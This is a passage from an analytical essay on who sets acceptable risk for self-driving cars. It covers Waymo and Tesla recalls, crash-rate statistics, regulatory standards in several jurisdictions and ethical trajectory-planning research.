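Waymo filed another recall, 26E-087, on the same day as the one for closed lanes. This one followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the car to stop and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

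The car had recognized the signal and obeyed it, so its gesture recognition and the priority it gave to police do not seem to have been at fault. An officer's order to stop holds until the officer lifts it, even if the driver can no longer see the officer. A car that acts only on its current view drops the order when the officer leaves that view. This car needed to keep the order in memory, just as a planner that limits its worst losses has to keep track of the losses already incurred on a trip.

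### Sorting the failures by cause

The public record supports this much:

| Case | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Wrong prediction, which brought a wrong priority into play |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote worker |
| Other school-bus cases after the fix | Unknown |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Failed perception of the signs |
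| Flooded road, April 2026 | Wrong priority or a misjudged depth |
| Officer directing traffic, May 2026 | Officer hidden from view and his order not retained |
| Work zones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Wrong priority, failed perception or both |
| Closed lanes and the traffic break, autumn 2026 | Unknown |

The original school-bus recall is the only one in which a wrong priority was plainly part of the cause, and even there the priority caused a problem only when combined with a wrong prediction. The recalls should therefore not all be counted as evidence that fixed objectives fail in new conditions. The Phoenix cars, for example, would presumably have stayed off the closed ramps if they had recognised the signs.

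Scoring each bad run with the car's own objective would help sort the uncertain cases, but outsiders cannot do this without seeing the objective. They also cannot tell whether a "priority" in a filing is a rule somebody wrote or a tendency the software learned in training. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its software more assertive. If so, Waymo changed its risk tolerance, but none of the filings links that change to a recall.

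Companies also write these filings themselves. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty for the school buses, the flood and the work zones, and put any explanation it gave elsewhere on the form. The regulator can demand more. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each school-bus incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of where others would go, with an explanation of each decision. Such evidence could show whether the car made a wrong prediction or had a wrong priority.

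Recalls also cover only failures. 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an out-of-control car hit a freeway wall in Los Angeles and stopped in front of a Waymo taxi, which steered round it. Waymo's co-chief executive chose to publish the video, so it is no more typical than the recalls, but it does show that the software can handle a sudden event that no map contains.

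### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. The strongest published evidence is a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. It compares Waymo's crash rates without a human at the wheel, up to the end of January 2025, with human crash rates for similar vehicles, roads and places. For collisions between vehicles at junctions, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and the rate of crashes that set off an airbag was 91% lower (76% to 98%). The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types.

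Waymo's own researchers conducted the study. Outsiders can check the crash data, which companies must report to NHTSA, but Waymo supplied the mileage. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its total accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars. Waymo has made other claims without giving uncertainty intervals, such as twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer (The Robot Report).

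Waymo's taxis drove the study's 56.7 million miles before the August 2025 software release and before they began carrying passengers on freeways. The study therefore does not cover freeway work zones or the software behind the school-bus recall. Data from later miles could cover both, but the taxis could still fail repeatedly in one situation while having a low average crash rate.

Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.4. Suppose also that 10 of every million miles pass through a certain kind of roadworks, where the fleet is 100 times as likely to crash as a human. Those miles add 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002 crashes per million miles, which raises the fleet's rate from 0.4 to 0.402. The fleet still has about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and nobody could detect the roadworks problem from the overall rate.

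Most of the failures behind the recalls would not appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault or from the 11 closed-lane events. This is only partly reassuring, because even if those 11 events were independent, the true chance of a collision per event could be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. They may not be independent, since three of them happened on the same day.

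Shared software makes such clusters likely. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars running the same program may all make the same mistake, as seven did on 18 May. Waymo reported in each of its school-bus, flood and work-zone filings that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect. Shared software also lets one update correct every car within days or weeks, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do. But a large fleet meets rare situations often. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises once in a million trips will come up about every two weeks.

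The choice of human baseline also matters. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its peer-reviewed model predicts a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy. But the model assumes that the human was already travelling at the car's speed when the child appeared. A careful person might have been driving more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby. The car's speed before braking reflects how much risk its designers accepted, rather than its skill at braking. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how the car is meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, including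 its speed.

For school buses, a fair comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that figure for each vehicle. Publicly, the company's chief safety officer has said only that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that he is confident they do better than people. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the cars had at least 16,000 encounters in the eight weeks of the original fault, and at most one related citation for every 1,300 encounters. A survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year by human drivers can't be compared directly with that rate, because it has no matching count of encounters and includes unrecorded passes, which citations leave out.

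## Who chooses the acceptable risk

Waymo's Safety Board, a committee inside the company, was deciding how much risk to schoolchildren was acceptable when it took human drivers' own violations into account before the school-bus recall. Engineers make the same kind of decision earlier, often without calling it one, when they set reward weights like those the Tartu team published. Standards committees approved the behaviour of ACAS X, but IEEE's guidance for cars leaves the braking values to each developer. Regulators decide where a car may drive, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. In a Tesla, the driver also makes part of the decision.

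### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but needs a person to supervise it. In October 2020, Tesla gave a limited group of customers a version that could roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must halt. Tesla's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (NHTSA, 2022), lists seven conditions for rolling through. The user had to enable the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at under 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be sufficient, every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

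The list is a written risk tolerance. Somebody at Tesla had decided when breaking the law was safe enough, including the speed (5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, presumably the round number in the code). The user only switched the feature on. InsideEVs describes three driving profiles from this period, of which Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops. Tesla's description of the third, Chill, mentioned only a longer following distance and fewer lane changes.

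Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided the next day to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries. The cars had done what their designers intended and what their users had chosen. The filing describes the danger only as a possible increase in the risk of collision and doesn't estimate its size.

Tesla's conditions address part of the safety objection, because a slow car at an empty junction endangers nobody. But the car had to judge that the junction was empty. A full stop gives the cameras and the supervising driver another second or two to detect a pedestrian they have missed, and gives the pedestrian time to react. The function therefore removed a safeguard against failed detection.

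### From Chill to Mad Max

The later profiles concern speed. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, lists five. Sloth, the default, keeps under the speed limit. Chill uses slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, and Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often. Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes even more often. According to Tesla's release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed, and the driver remains responsible for the car's speed at all times.

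The same update changed the function of the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which had adjusted the maximum speed and now selects a driving profile. In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a Larry's World columnist found that only the Sloth profile stayed within the speed limit. Chill exceeded it by a couple of miles per hour, and Standard by enough to get a ticket. This was one person's test, but it shows that the driver now chooses a profile while Tesla's engineers decide how fast that profile drives. The available profiles also vary by country. The Australian release that The Driven tested in June 2026 had four, and Mad Max was not among them.

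In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max, a setting that let users speed, and said that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law (Shepardson, 2025). The agency had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations. Its letter to Tesla that December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2025), lists red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings as examples of the alleged defect, but not speeding. Mad Max had not led to a recall by the end of the year, although an earlier setting that let users roll through stop signs was recalled within days of NHTSA's meetings with Tesla.

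That reminder only works if the car has a driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The evidence is three video links, with no crashes or injuries. Opening a petition means only that the agency will consider whether to investigate. But if the allegation is right, the company alone made the decision to speed past a school.

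### Whether a passenger can accept risk for a pedestrian

Suppose a road has a 30 mph limit and a car set to a faster driving profile travels at 38 mph. The passenger saves about 25 seconds over a mile. If a child steps out 19.6 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², it would stop just short of the child from 30 mph but hit the child at about 26 mph from 38 mph.

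A passenger who chooses a faster driving profile gets all of the saved time but, protected by a bumper and airbags, bears little of the danger. Nobody objects to a profile that corners harder and makes its own passengers queasy, because they consented to it. Their consent doesn't justify a risk to people outside the car who had no say in the choice.

The best reply is that people have always made this choice. A driver in a hurry accelerates, and a passenger can ask a taxi driver to go faster. Society tolerates this within limits that it enforces with fines, licences and prison. The reply supports letting users choose among lawful driving styles, but not unlawful ones. A product that offers speeding as an option also makes it easier to choose across a whole fleet.

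Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that most Americans in their online surveys approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. Respondents wanted other people to buy these cars, but preferred for themselves a car that protected its passengers. If each owner decides how their car weighs passengers against pedestrians, the overall result may therefore be one that the same owners would vote against.

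### The legal standards in late 2026

Few of the laws state a number:

| Rules | Standard | Measurable level of risk | Who settles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, draft of June 2026 | Equivalent to careful and competent human drivers | None | The transport secretary, guided by ten principles |
| UN regulation, June 2026 | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | None | The manufacturer, subject to audit and approval |
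| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk | An indicative death rate | The manufacturer, who may justify another measure |
| US federal law | No defect that creates an unreasonable risk | None | The manufacturer, until the regulator intervenes |
| California, April 2026 | No unreasonable risk, plus a safety case | Test mileage only | The state's DMV |

Britain has explained its choice in the most detail. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The draft statement, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes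 people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and rejected it. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, local collision records are unreliable in some police areas, and crash figures become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The first problem also led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to doubt test driving, because fatal crashes are too rare to count without driving an enormous distance.

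The draft therefore describes how a self-driving vehicle should behave. It should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and know its own limits. An examiner can test some of this, such as whether the vehicle follows the Highway Code's advice to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. Other parts are open to interpretation, such as the request that vehicles be "considerate around" pedestrians and other vulnerable people. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne consider this wording weaker than the careful and competent standard. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the trade body techUK, supports using behaviours instead of numbers and calls for regulators to apply the principles flexibly. Parliament must still approve the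 final statement.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its regulation on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible tests and simulations, monitor their vehicles in service, and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Autonomous Vehicle International gave the start date as about a month after adoption, while the British department expected early 2027.

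ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, defines "unreasonable risk" as a risk that is unacceptable in a given context under society's moral concepts. A manufacturer that has to prove that there is no such risk must first decide which risks society considers unacceptable.

The EU regulation comes closest to settling who chooses the acceptable risk. As published in 2022, it gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for comparable transport services, though a manufacturer may justify a different measure. This limit is a tenth of the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed for human drivers, and a hundred times the rate they thought the public would want from machines.

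American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a problem appears, through investigations and recalls like those of Tesla and Waymo. States control permission to operate. California's rules of April 2026 require a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy a car commercially (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Those miles are weak evidence of safety, because a car that completes 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have a true rate of 60 injury crashes per million miles, at the 95% confidence level.

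California's new enforcement powers matter more. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area, road types, hours, speed or weather. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their vehicles out.

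Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to report a traffic offence to the company through a notice of noncompliance, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. A company that fails to do so may lose its permit, under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026). The rules specify no penalty for the offence itself, according to the Assembly's paper. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine, whereas the DMV treats a company's notice as evidence and decides how much weight to give it.

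### What people ask for

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) is the most direct survey on the question. The researchers asked 499 people in China whether they would accept traffic risks of various sizes. Some answered about human drivers and others about self-driving cars, so nobody compared the two directly. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. For half the respondents to find the risk from self-driving cars broadly acceptable, it had to be about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

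The British department cites an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Waymo compared with human drivers. By that measure, Waymo's cars would be between six and seven times as safe, which would meet the first criterion but fall far short of the second.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) offer an explanation for such high demands in another paper called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*. People distrust algorithms, and most also believe they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she is twice as safe as the average driver would expect to be less safe in a car that is 50% safer than average. If this explanation is right, part of the demand comes from people overestimating their own driving, and a regulator who met it in full would delay cars that could save lives.

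British respondents have been less demanding, though they answered a different question. In an earlier consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it. The department later commissioned six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more when they understood that it was above the average driver's level. They found "competent and careful" ambiguous and described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash rates. Unlike a survey of odds, the workshops let people ask questions before they answered, but the groups were small.

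People's answers also seem to depend on whether they ride in the cars or share the road with them. The Assembly's paper cites a Berkeley survey in San Francisco in which 72.5% of riders trusted driverless cars, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. Riders have chosen to get in, so they were probably more trusting to begin with. Even so, the people who bear the risk without getting a ride trusted the cars less. In a national poll for a road-safety campaign group, 61% of Americans said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

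### The Moral Machine and everyday risk

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of public opinion on driverless cars, measured which lives people would save in a crash, not how much risk they would accept. Visitors to a website chose between two outcomes for a driverless car with failed brakes, such as killing three elderly passengers or three young pedestrians. People from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million choices. Their strongest preferences were to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. The strength of these preferences varied by region, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. The visitors were self-selected, and young men were overrepresented.

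Critics object that such dilemmas hardly ever occur. A real car has no information about who will die or how old they are, and if its brakes work, it brakes. Thousands of times a day, its software has to set how much room to give a cyclist or how fast to pass a row of parked cars. The experiment includes no such choices, so an engineer couldn't use the answers to work out the right speed outside a school.

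Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the experiment's designers, reply in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019) that the dilemma reappears in the statistics. A car that always keeps slightly further from lorries and closer to cyclists will, over millions of trips, save some passengers and kill some cyclists, although no single trip looks like a dilemma. This explains convincingly why the distribution of risk matters, but it doesn't show that the original data apply to such choices, because a person who would save the pedestrian in a forced choice may think differently about a tiny change in probability.

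In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules that excluded some of the preferences the website later recorded. In an unavoidable accident, a car may not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rules also say that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who don't. Applied to everyday driving, that last principle would prevent a car from making a pedestrian less safe to save its passenger time.

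### A planner that divides risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned principles of this kind into software. For each path the car could take, the planner estimates the risk to each road user as

risk = probability of a collision × expected harm

Harm depends on things such as speed and whether the person has a car around them, so a cyclist counts as more exposed than a lorry driver. The planner then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever would be worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and respect a maximum acceptable risk. Leaving out responsibility and the maximum, a simplified version of the score is

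J = w<sub>1</sub>·(total risk) + w<sub>2</sub>·(differences in risk between people) + w<sub>3</sub>·(worst harm to anyone)

and the car prefers the path with the lowest J.

An invented example shows what the weights do. A car is overtaking a cyclist and can pass close, move over, or move over less. The numbers are risks of serious injury per million such manoeuvres, and w<sub>1</sub> is 1 and w<sub>3</sub> is 0:

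| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Move well over | 3 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Move partly over | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

If w<sub>2</sub> is below one third, the car passes close to the cyclist, because that path has the lowest total risk. Between one third and one half, it moves well over, which protects the cyclist best. Above one half, where equality gets the most weight, it moves only partly over. This doubles the cyclist's risk compared with the middle setting, to spare the passenger one injury per million. So even a principle with universal support can produce a result few people would want, depending on the value of w<sub>2</sub>.

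Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and published their code. The simulations show that a planner can calculate and redistribute risk in general traffic, not just in a few staged dilemmas, but they can't show that a given distribution is fair. The results also depend on the estimates of probability and harm. Much of the design is compatible with the German rules, since the planner doesn't need to know anyone's age or sex, and minimising total risk resembles the general programming that the commission allowed. But neither the commission's rules nor the five principles give a value for w<sub>2</sub>.

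If an engineer chooses the weights, the process differs little from tuning a reward by hand, except that outsiders can see the result. Censi and colleagues wanted public regulation to set the priorities that concern safety, and the same argument applies here. A regulator could fix the weights. More realistically, it could set only the maximum risk to any one person and require companies to disclose their weights. None of the standards in force or in draft goes that far.

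### Expertise, authority and the distribution of harm

Developers have a strong claim to decide the details. They have the data, understand how changing one weight affects the rest of the car's behaviour, and can correct a fleet in days. Slow or overcautious regulation also leads to more deaths if driverless cars are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars could do 1% of the driving with half the deaths, each year of delay would result in about 200 more deaths. The British department uses this reasoning, without the numbers, to reject a standard higher than "careful and competent".

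The calculation takes as given what a regulator is supposed to check. Developers also benefit from faster approval, and the public sees only what developers disclose. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise lost its driverless permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the incident but stopped it before the dragging.

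The case for public authority starts with the people outside the car, who have no contract with the company and cannot opt out. They also suffer harms that crash rates don't measure. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one call from the city's dispatchers was on hold for 53 minutes. Only a public body can weigh such harms against passengers' convenience and answer to voters for the result. It is also disputed which public body should decide. Self-driving taxi pilot schemes in Britain need the local transport authority's consent (Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026)). In San Francisco, the county's transport authority could only ask a state commission to refuse Waymo's expansion.

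However, regulators often lack the information to set a level of risk, as the British department admits about its own pilots. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was in use for 15 months before the recall. Officials also face blame for a death caused by a car they approved, but almost none for deaths that a delayed car would have prevented, so they may set safety requirements too high. Targeted restrictions reduce this problem by letting a regulator respond to a fault in fog or around roadworks without taking every car off the road.

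Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the premise, which both sides often share, that driverless cars are acceptable if they reduce total harm. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that a better average does not excuse shifting risk onto particular groups, such as pedestrians, or driving in a way that would be negligent for a human. Suppose human drivers kill six vehicle occupants and four pedestrians over some distance, and a driverless fleet would kill one occupant and five pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 25% so that occupants could be safer. RoSPA, a British safety charity, similarly worries that aggregate comparisons with human drivers hide important differences.

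The best answer to Koopman is that refusing the fleet in this example would leave four more people dead. Today's traffic also distributes risk unfairly, and nobody demands that every new road or bus route leave each group at least as safe as before. A strict version of that demand is impossible to meet, because some group will do worse by chance if a regulator divides people finely enough. Koopman's argument is strongest when the group can be identified in advance and the developer could change the cause. Children at a school bus are such a group, and a low overall crash rate did not justify leaving that fault unfixed. Waymo claims a large fall in pedestrian injury crashes, which suggests that its cars have not made pedestrians in general less safe, though this evidence comes from only one company.

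The British draft adopts a moderate version of the argument. Its sixth principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define "disproportionate", so the transport secretary would have to decide whether one extra pedestrian death is disproportionate if five people in cars are saved.
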